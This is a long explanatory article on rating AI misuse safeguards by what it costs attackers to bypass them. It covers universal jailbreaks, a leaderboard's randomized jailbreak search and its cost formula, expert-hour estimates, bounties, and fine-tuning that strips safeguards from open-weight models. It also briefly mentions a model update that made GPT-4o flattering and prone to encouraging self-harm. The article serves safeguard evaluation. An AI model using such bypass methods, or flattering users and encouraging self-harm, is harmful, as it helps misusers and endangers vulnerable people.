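# Judging misuse safeguards by what it costs attackers to bypass them, and choosing the attacker budget

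## Why anyone would put a price on breaking a safeguard

A misuse safeguard is a measure to stop people from getting harmful help from an AI model, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, screen inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stress-tests these measures with the leading AI companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that it had found a way past the safeguards in every system it had tested. Some evaluators have concluded from results like this that, if every safeguard can be broken, the useful thing to know about one is its cost to bypass, meaning how much money, time, computing power and skill a stated kind of attacker needs to get past it.

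### Safeguards and the ways around them

Users reach a hosted model only through the developer's service, so the developer can filter, monitor, patch and ban. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups safeguards by function. System safeguards, such as refusal training and separate monitoring models, stop someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep the person out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working as new attacks appear. Developers stack these measures because they expect individual ones to fail. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes the aim of the stack as making prohibited activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable", a more modest goal than making it impossible.

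With an open-weight model, most of that stack is gone. Anyone can download the model's learned parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them. They can switch off the monitors, and AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained-in refusals. The developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer. Any remaining protection has to be in the parameters themselves. For example, the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI saw early evidence that this can work, but said it is unclear how targeted or effective it is in practice. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how much further training or alteration a model withstands before a suppressed ability returns.

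A jailbreak is a technique that gets a hosted model to answer a request its safeguards should have stopped. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 75% of them. The difference matters because serious misuse rarely takes just one answer. OpenAI assumes that someone working on a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would wear them down. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker pays once to develop it and can then ask as many questions as they like. The universal jailbreaks AISI found produced forbidden information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

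### What the attack success rate leaves out

Researchers commonly compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. This rate alone doesn't measure how strong a safeguard is.

Two safeguards can look equally strong by attack success rate even though one is far more expensive to break. In an invented example, attacks on both safeguards succeed on 5% of attempts, but each attempt on the first costs ten cents of computing, while each attempt on the second takes a specialist two weeks, worth $8,000. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over a conversation, calculates expected cost per success by dividing the average effort per attempt by the success rate, and uses the result to compare defended models with an undefended one. By that formula, a successful attack costs $2 against the first safeguard and $160,000 against the second.

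Many cheap attempts can also give an attacker a good chance of success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack. They also gave Llama 2, a small and now old open-weight model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try, but when they repeated each request 100 times, their stricter automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of the outputs were incoherent and nobody had validated the judge, so the 50% figure is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that repeated tries raised the success rate.

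The formula can mislead, though, because the same success rate can arise in different ways. A rate of 5% could mean that every request gets through one time in twenty, so sixty tries will probably succeed. It could also mean that one request in twenty always gets through and the rest never do, so sixty tries at a blocked request would all fail.

The attack success rate also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the safeguard. In the same study, attacks that relied on translation succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% under the stricter judge. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. When the researchers changed how many responses two other attacks could draw on (and, for one of them, how it searched), the one that had led by 32 percentage points fell behind by 50. Maple,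 Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, add that variants of one attack may succeed on different requests, so an attacker who tries several can succeed on more requests than the best variant would alone.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, object that the attack success rate counts an instant success the same as one that took hundreds of calls to the model, although each extra call gives the developer another chance to notice. They reduce the score for each success by an amount that grows with the square of the number of extra calls, up to a maximum of one fifth. For one attack, the adjusted score on all three models is exactly four fifths of the plain one (60% becomes 48%, 31% becomes 24.8%, 17% becomes 13.6%), so every success drew the full penalty and the adjustment added no information. Menon and Cheng also chose the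 one-fifth maximum themselves, and the penalty has no unit that can be compared with an attacker's budget.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, come closer to pricing an attack. They object that the success rate "ignores the cost of the attack", and they count how many plans an automated attacker tries before one succeeds, up to ten. They then add up the share of tasks broken within one plan, within two, and so on up to ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are both broken on 60% of tasks. If every break on the first model comes with the first plan, its total is 6. If every break on the second comes with the tenth, its total is 0.6. The measure therefore distinguishes two models that have the same success rate. However, it counts only the number of plans, and some plans may cost more than others.

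To measure cost, the evaluator instead fixes the degree of success and records the effort needed to reach it. AISI did this for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. It found a universal jailbreak for each, and the two performed about equally well. The first took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than 7 hours and a new technique. Success rate alone would not have shown this roughly 40-fold difference in expert time.

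An evaluator who prices a bypass still needs a judge to decide what counts as one. Under the refusal-phrase test, those translation attacks would have looked like inexpensive bypasses.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for judging safeguards by cost goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody can break every known safeguard, given enough effort.
2. Every attacker has limited money, time, computing power and skill.
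3. A cost above what an attacker can or will pay deters them.
4. So the strength of a safeguard against an attacker is the cost it imposes on them.

Nobody has proved that every safeguard can be broken, but experience so far points that way fairly consistently. Besides AISI's record up to 2025, The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The argument for measuring cost would hold even if someone built an unbreakable safeguard, since the cost of breaking it would be infinite. The argument also depends on red-teaming (tests in which experts play the attacker) to produce an estimate of effort, for both hosted and open-weight models, that bears some relation to what a real attacker would spend, which is harder than showing that a safeguard can be broken.

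Every attacker has limits, but that fact is useful only when someone puts a number on them. The attacker budget is the most that a specified kind of attacker is able and willing to spend. Evaluators who group attackers by resources, from hobbyists to funded actors, are sorting them into budget tiers. Whoever sets the budgets has to defend them with evidence about attackers, because testing the model can't show how much people are able and willing to spend.

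The argument seems weakest when it relies on deterrence, which fits ordinary computer crime best. *Security Without Detection* (2025), a paper on protecting networked devices by raising the attacker's costs, calculates that even on pessimistic assumptions the attacker spends over 100 times what the defender does, and treats this as enough to deter adversaries who value the target below $10,000. But its reasoning is about attackers who want a profit. Someone who wants to kill a great many people is not weighing costs against revenue and may spend everything they have, so the cost stops them only if they cannot afford it. Even then, they may be able to afford it later, which is why a cost has to be converted into a delay, the time for which the safeguard keeps a capability from an attacker with a given budget. OpenAI states the premise more cautiously, saying that refusals and bans create friction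 for someone who must keep coming back. That friction is real, but a universal jailbreak removes much of it.

The last step, from cost to strength, follows from the other three only if the attacker has no cheaper way to get the same help, such as another model, and the help is worth having. An estimate of expected harm has to account for both conditions.

### What a safe rating measures

Makers of safes have the same problem, since a burglar with enough time and equipment can open any safe. Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing company now called UL, therefore rates safes in minutes under its standard UL 687. To earn the rating TL-15 (TL for "tool"), a safe has to keep out two skilled testers for 15 minutes. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, the safe fails if the testers open the door or make a hole of six square inches, which is barely big enough for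 a hand.

The test conditions are strict. The testers get the blueprints in advance and may take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary takes much longer than the rating. A TL-30 rating means 30 minutes and more tools than TL-15. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, explains that the testers also get abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The highest rating in UL (2009) is TXTL-60X6, for which the testers also use torches and explosives. For TL-15 and TL-30, they attack only the door and front face, so the rating doesn't cover a burglar who goes in through the back. For ratings ending in X6, they attack the body too.

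A weaker rating for household safes requires 5 minutes of resistance to one man with a hammer and a crowbar. This rating and TL-15 assume different attackers, so their minutes can't be compared, and the household rating is not a third of a TL-15. A rating in minutes is meaningful only if it also specifies who attacks the safe, with what tools, and from which side.

The same goes for a jailbreak. AISI's 7 hours were hours of expert work, and it expects that a novice would take far longer. A model can also have weak spots, like the unprotected back wall. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, an AISI researcher describes a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. A different attacker can also get the opposite result. FAR.AI's automated toolkit found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship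 at the time, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's system card, notes that AISI developed some of its attacks on GPT-5.6 within hours, but with extensive "grey-box" access, a partial view of the defences that ordinary users lack, similar to having the blueprints in a UL test.

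The comparison with safes fails in two ways. A burglar who cracks a safe gets into only that safe, whereas a universal jailbreak works for anyone who learns of it until the developer patches it. Safe makers also have an agreed test, but there is no agreed way to judge whether a model's safeguards against biological misuse are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. The report recommends that developers publish how easily their safeguards can be bypassed, and sketches "safeguard levels" for judging a deployment against different threat actors.

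### What it costs, who can pay, and what harm it prevents

People who discuss what it costs to bypass a safeguard tend to confuse three questions. Suppose a red team finds that a universal jailbreak for chemical-weapons requests costs $20,000 (an invented figure). That finding answers one of the questions, which is how much a bypass costs an attacker with that team's skills and tools.

A group with $200,000 can afford to break the safeguard, but a hobbyist with $1,000 cannot. The red team could not have learned either fact by attacking the model.

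How much harm the safeguard prevents also depends on uplift, which is how much having the model increases an attacker's chance of success. If the model provides no more help with chemistry than a library does, the safeguard prevents almost no harm, however expensive it is to break. Even a very good model might give little uplift to the group with $200,000 if that group already employs chemists who have little use for it. In that case, the safeguard fails against the only attacker who can afford the bypass, but it may still prevent most of the harm the model would have added, because it keeps out the people the model would have helped.

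In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues keep these steps separate. Their hypothetical developer first has red-teamers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then uses the estimate in a quantitative model of uplift. AISI similarly warns that its own comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours measured whether the models complied, and that a compliant answer can still be wrong or beyond what a novice could use.

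## Measuring the cost of bypassing a hosted model's safeguards

The most direct way to learn what a bypass costs is to carry one out and add up the spending. In July 2026 FAR.AI published its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks hosted models by the price of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues attacked four flagship models for the ranking: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. They also published their formula, so anyone can check how much of each price comes from the safeguards and how much from the team's testing method.

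### The search

The team began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks combine in more than 100 million ways, too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Each combination, or "variant", can be used with any harmful request and doesn't change in response to the model's answers.

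The team ran the variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half of the requests ask for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. An answer counts as a success only if three automated checks confirm that it complies, addresses the request, and contains enough of the harmful content on a checklist. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it clears the 75% bar in any one domain.

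Running every variant on every request against four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so each variant was first tried on 8 requests per domain. Variants that succeeded on at least half of them were tried on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72. A variant that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing the first screen.

### From a search to a price

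The simplest measure of cost is the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For random search, this comes to about $58 for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 jailbreaks). The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and some of those 63 may be small variations on the same trick. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore calculate what a hypothetical attacker would spend before finding the first one. This attacker takes the variants in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If fewer than 4 succeed, they drop it. Otherwise they keep going, up to 103 attempts, to make sure that the variant really is universal, and they stop at the first one that passes. The expected cost is a product of four factors:

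cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt is the average charge for one request and its answer at the developer's rates.

Each candidate takes 8 + 95s attempts on average, where s is the average chance that a candidate survives the screen. The full 103 attempts are enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting a bad candidate and a 20% risk of rejecting a good one.

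The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number of successes in it. Successes can be fractional because a variant that succeeded on exactly 75% of requests might well fail a retest. The formula counts such a variant as a little over a third of a success.

The last factor depends on how many building blocks the successful variants share. For ten successes, the factor is 1 if they have no blocks in common and 10 if they all use the same blocks, because they then count as one success.

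Here is the formula with invented numbers. A pool holds 100 candidates, each attempt costs 2 cents, and one candidate in ten survives the screen. The attacker makes 8 screening attempts per candidate and an average of 9.5 more, for a total of 17.5 attempts costing 35 cents. If 4 of the 100 candidates are universal, the attacker works through 25 candidates and spends $8.75. If those 4 are two ideas in two versions each, the correction doubles the number of candidates to 50 and the cost to $17.50. An attacker who skipped the screen and made all 103 attempts on each of those 50 candidates would pay $103.

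The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. An attacker drawing at random from the pool will find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks, so the duplicates shouldn't raise the attacker's expected cost. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how exposed the model would be after the developer had fixed one technique.

### One model, three prices

In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that Grok's weakest domain, cyber, was "reachable for $24". The appendix gives $206 for the same model and domain. The $24 is the average spend per jailbreak found. It can be lower than the overall figure of $58 because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts only once overall. The $206 is what the hypothetical attacker would pay after accounting for the stricter confirmation, the discount for borderline successes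 and the correction for duplicates. A third figure, $954, is for an attacker who doesn't screen.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | In 500 expert-made variants | Average spend per jailbreak, random search | Hypothetical attacker's cost, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
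| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

None of the three prices for Grok is wrong, but the differences between them matter more for some uses than for others. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula and found that the order of the models never changed, though the dollar amounts changed a lot. Depending on how the attacker screens, Grok's median price across the five domains runs from $120 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. The prices are good enough to rank the models but hard to compare with an attacker budget, because an attacker with $500 can afford to bypass Grok's safeguards under some settings and not under others.

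The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". This seems inconsistent with the technical report, in which no variant was universal for biology on Grok 4.5 and most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain. The appendix gives no finite biology price for any of the four models, probably because all four services blocked at least four fifths of plain biology requests before the model generated anything. In the other domains, Gemini's service blocked almost no requests.

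### What an expert changes

The expert-made pool was half the size of the random one but produced far more jailbreaks, even though the red-teamer wasn't targeting a particular model. On Grok, 385 of the expert-made variants worked (77%), compared with 63 of the random ones (6.3%). On Gemini, 231 worked (46%), compared with 18 (1.8%). The expert-made variants did best in the same places where random search had done well, so the expertise seems to have gone into exploiting known weak spots rather than finding new ones.

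With the expert's pool, an attacker on Grok would expect to test one or two candidates before finding a universal jailbreak. The charges for using the model would then hardly matter, and the main cost would be the expert's time, which the formula leaves out. The $58 is therefore the price for an attacker with no skill but a very good toolkit, which is an odd combination. Timm and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that their estimate assumes an attacker with their tools and that for anyone else it shows relative difficulty, not an absolute price.

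### What "over $14,200" means

When no variant succeeds, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. To get a finite number, the team replaces the zero with 3, following a standard statistical result called the rule of three. If a share p of all variants would work, the chance that n random draws all fail is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, a success rate above 0.3% would therefore be surprising. At exactly 0.3%, an attacker would need to test 333 candidates on average, and the floor is the cost of testing them.

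The floor is a third of what it would cost the hypothetical attacker to try the whole pool. If each candidate costs a hypothetical $1 to test and the safeguard stops them all, a team that tries 300 candidates will report a floor of $100, and a team that tries 30,000 will report $10,000 for the same safeguard. The floor also doubles if the developer doubles its prices. Because the floor rises with the size of the test and the developer's prices, a higher floor doesn't mean a stronger safeguard.

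The published floors are also odd because they are $14,200 for every model and domain without a jailbreak, even though the models' prices differ. They don't change when the attacker screens candidates. By the printed formula, an attacker whose candidates all fail the screen makes 8 attempts on each instead of 103, which should cut the floor to about a thirteenth. The floors with and without screening could match only if every candidate passed the screen, which can't be right for the models that resisted best. The $14,200 must depend on some further assumption.

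Timm and colleagues also word their conclusion too strongly. They say with 95% confidence that anyone looking for a universal jailbreak, if one exists, will spend at least $14,200. Even if we accept that figure, the rule of three only makes it a lower bound on the average cost over many searches, and most searches end before the average. If 0.3% of variants worked, 63% of attackers would find one before they had tried 333, and one in twenty would find one within the first 17, after spending about $730. For a claim about what a single attacker will have to spend, $730 is closer to the figure that 95% confidence can support.

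The claim also covers only attackers who draw at random from FAR.AI's building blocks. AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. If that report is right, a jailbreak of the kind the floor describes exists, but we can't tell from the leaderboard what it cost to find.

FAR.AI's announcement is worded more carefully on this point than the technical report, saying that an attacker would "likely" need more than $14,000 to find a jailbreak "in this way". The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), is worded less carefully and puts the cost "above $14,200 and rising". This lower bound rises only if someone keeps testing without finding a jailbreak.

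It would be safer to report only that the search found no jailbreak within the amount spent. Talokar and colleagues, who count an attacker's plans instead of dollars, handle failed searches with survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If all ten plans fail on a task, they record it as unbroken within the budget and don't have to guess when it would have broken. For the leaderboard, this would mean plotting jailbreaks found against dollars spent. The curves for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be flat up to the amount that FAR.AI actually spent.

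### What the search could have missed

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the automated judges. The judges wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the true successes. Timm and colleagues say the missed successes don't affect the comparison between models, since the miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar.

The judges' misses could affect the universal jailbreak results more than the paper suggests. If the misses were spread evenly, a variant that worked on every request would score only about 76%, just over the 75% bar, and one that worked on 95% would score about 73% and fail. In biology the judges missed 20 of 60 true successes, so even a perfect variant would score about 67%. The misses probably aren't spread evenly, because a strong jailbreak may produce answers that are easier to recognise. The expert-made variants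 did yield ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the bar can be reached. But the judges' misses, as well as the safeguards, could help explain the missing biology prices.

The judges' miss rate is unknown for the best-defended models. The hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review none of them was a true success that the judges could have missed. For these models, a single missed jailbreak would replace the lower bound on the cost of a bypass with an actual cost.

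A bigger gap is that the team left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach depending on how the model responds, because they cost much more to run. The team notes that these attacks can work particularly well on the most robust models. Cisco's security researchers tested 15 hosted models with both single requests and extended conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the two tests ranked the models differently. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single requests to 73% in conversation, and the rates for Anthropic's models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate on single requests but the lowest of all in conversation, about 8%.

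Cisco measured success rates, not prices, and tested older models than those on the leaderboard. Its results are still a reason to doubt that the leaderboard's ranking, which stayed the same under every change to the formula, would also stay the same under a different attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a similar finding from a tracker run by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

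The formula also has no term for the cost of getting caught, so the leaderboard accounts for safeguards that block answers but not for those that remove attackers, such as account bans. Confirming one jailbreak takes around a hundred harmful requests in a single domain, and if the developer bans accounts, this could become the most expensive part of the search.

### Counting computing operations

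Dollar prices change whenever a developer changes its rates. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting the arithmetic operations that an attack requires. The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher's "work factor" is the computing effort needed to break it. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or produces. The total for an attack covers the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. The paper's main measure is the average number of operations per request at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

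One study tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack. On the Qwen2.5 models, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the computation needed for the heaviest attack from 20 to 400 trillion operations. A lighter attack using ready-made templates went only from 8 to 23 trillion operations, and it still succeeded on 94% of requests. Testing only the heaviest attack would have made the larger model seem twenty times harder to break.

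Safety training had mixed effects too. For a 4-billion-parameter model, extra safety training raised the compute needed for the template attack from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. The heavy attack had never reached the 50% mark on the original model, but it did on the safety-trained one after 189 trillion operations. An attacker who can use either will pick the one that needs less compute, so the cost to bypass rose by about 16% despite the new weakness to the heavy attack. The cost to bypass has to be the minimum over all available attacks, but an evaluator can only take the minimum over the attacks they tried.

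Counting operations works well for comparing attacks on the same machine, but it is a less convincing measure of what holds an attacker back. The heavy attack took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, each request costs at most 10 cents, so computing power isn't what stops attackers here. The calculation is also difficult for hosted models because it needs the number of parameters, which developers of leading models usually keep secret. Ehghaghi and colleagues leave such models, along with adaptive attacks, to future work.

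### Counting expert hours

AISI measures the working time of its own experts, which is the scarce resource for attacks that need skill. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government described the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That description is generous, because the comparison covers only two systems and one kind of request. The later figure of six hours for OpenAI's cyber safeguards, also reported in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), is slightly lower. It doesn't show that safeguards have got weaker, because the model, the developer's filters and the subject were all different.

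Evaluators have to measure how many hours it takes to bypass a model's safeguards, because they can't infer this from how capable the model is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, capability scores explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. The hours reflect how much effort the developer has put into the safeguards.

A count of expert hours leaves out preparation. The Star describes AISI's team using a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts. Somebody had to write that algorithm first, and an attacker without it would need much longer than six hours. Automation can also reduce the hours without any change in the safeguard. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, a bypass that used to take an expert a week might need only an afternoon of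 the expert's time, plus a large bill for queries. Reporting only the hours would then understate the safeguard's strength, and reporting only the bill would overstate it.

Evaluations should therefore report both hours and dollars, along with the tools the attacker started with. As a rough check, 7 hours of an expert's time at a made-up rate of $150 an hour costs $1,050, well below the leaderboard's floor of $14,200. The two figures are compatible because a skilled person doesn't search at random, but an evaluator who had only the floor might judge the safeguard against the wrong budgets.

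Some evaluators grade jailbreaks on a scale instead of measuring their cost in dollars or hours. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scale gives each jailbreak two grades from 0 to 3, one for how easy it is to discover and one for how easy it is to deploy. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet. Such grades can help a developer decide what to fix first, but they can't be compared with an attacker's budget because nobody knows how many dollars or hours separate a 1 from a 2.

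### Reading the price from a market

All of these methods depend on the evaluator's skill. If the red team isn't very good, the safeguard will look expensive to break. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a way around this for ordinary software, in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*. He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a weakness in it, and suggested using a market to measure it. A company could offer to buy a new weakness and raise its offer until someone accepts. If nobody accepts $10,000, finding one presumably costs more than that, even for the person who could do it most cheaply. If somebody sells one for $30,000, it presumably cost them less than that.

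Developers already do something like this when they offer bounties for jailbreaks. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology questions. A big advantage of a bounty over a red team is that the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance who is good at jailbreaking or what they will try.

The inference holds only if the offer reaches the people who could claim it and stays open long enough for them to try. Many bounties admit only approved applicants who agree to keep quiet, which shrinks the market. The price can also overstate the cost, because a finder might hold out for more than the work cost if the jailbreak is worth more to someone else. The cheapest finder is probably a gifted specialist, and a would-be poisoner who has never done this before would need far longer unless they could buy or copy the specialist's result.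 FAR.AI warns in its announcement that its own prices are not market prices.

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which it described in early 2025, are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Its trials of them are an early example of how much the measured cost of a bypass depends on who takes part. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. There, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got the model to answer all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid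 out $55,000.

The results of the private and public trials don't conflict, even before allowing for the changes to the system. The rule of three applies to hours as well, so no successes in 3,000 hours of private testing is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. The public trial's rate was lower, at one per 3,700 hours, so its success doesn't show that the private trial was too soft. But the private trial couldn't support the claim that no amount of effort would bypass the safeguard.

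The public trial also shows that a market price can be far from the cost of the work. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the participants' 3,700 hours would have cost $185,000, more than three times what Anthropic paid. Most participants earned nothing, and presumably took part because they enjoyed it or hoped to win. An attacker would have to pay the full $185,000 to hire that much work at the same wage, but might pay nothing if enthusiastic volunteers did it.

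## Measuring the cost of undoing safeguards in an open-weight model

Someone who attacks a hosted model has to send every attempt through the developer's service, and each attempt costs money and might get their account banned. With an open-weight model, nobody sees the failed attempts, so the attacker can make as many as they can afford.

The developer also can't do anything about a successful attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

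The first person to undo the safeguards of an open-weight model can publish the altered parameters, and everyone else then only has to download them. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Evaluators are therefore trying to measure the cost to the first attacker who is willing to share the altered model.

### Steps, tokens, operations and dollars

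The best-studied way to undo a safeguard is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of texts. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance as an amount of fine-tuning, which they count in four units:

- A step is one adjustment of the parameters, which the training program makes after the model has processed a batch of texts.
- The number of tokens is the number of steps times the number of tokens in a batch.
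- The computing power is roughly six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as for running the model, because training also has to work out how to change each parameter.
- The dollar cost is the number of hours on graphics cards times the rental price.

Training steps are the most common unit, but they can be misleading because the amount of work in a step depends on the batch size. A thousand steps with 64 texts per batch use eight times as much text and computing power as a thousand steps with 8 texts of the same length per batch.

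Examples and steps are easy to confuse. Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best defence that outside teams have tested lasted only several hundred steps. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeat this comparison in *TamperBench* but give both figures in steps. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps, so part of the apparent gap between developers' claims and independent tests could be a difference in units.

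### Keeping the model from learning

Most safeguards in open-weight models suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), including researchers from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, tried instead to keep models from learning about biological threats. They removed related documents from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

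The filter used a list of suspicious terms that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. In the strictest version, the team removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

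The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer correctly from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the choices are never shown side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

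The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, is meant to scramble a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned on harmless text unrelated to biology, whereas the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

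The attack ended at 10,000 steps, and the ability had not come back by then. Like the leaderboard's $14,200, this result is a lower bound for one kind of attack, and a longer or better attack might succeed.

### What 10,000 steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 graphics cards. If that is the time for one run, a run uses about 34 card-hours and would cost about $70 to $200, assuming a rental price of $2 to $6 per card-hour. The table applies the same rate to other numbers of steps.

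| Steps | Tokens | Card-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 million | 1 | $2–6 |
| 3,000 | 90 million | 10 | $20–60 |
| 10,000 | 305 million | 34 | $70–200 |
| 100,000 | 3 billion | 340 | $700–2,000 |

A safeguard that lasts several hundred steps therefore costs a few dollars of computing to undo. Making it last 10,000 steps would be a big technical advance, but would raise that cost to at most $200. Even a further tenfold improvement wouldn't stop anyone who has $2,000.

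Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They write that a model might resist thousands of steps and still fall to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. That cost matches the table, but a few minutes seems too short for a model of this size unless the attacker rents many GPUs at once.

*Deep Ignorance*, which shares some authors with the later paper, concedes that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run more. The main obstacle to fine-tuning is getting started, and a step count measures only what comes after that.

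### The same model written in different numbers

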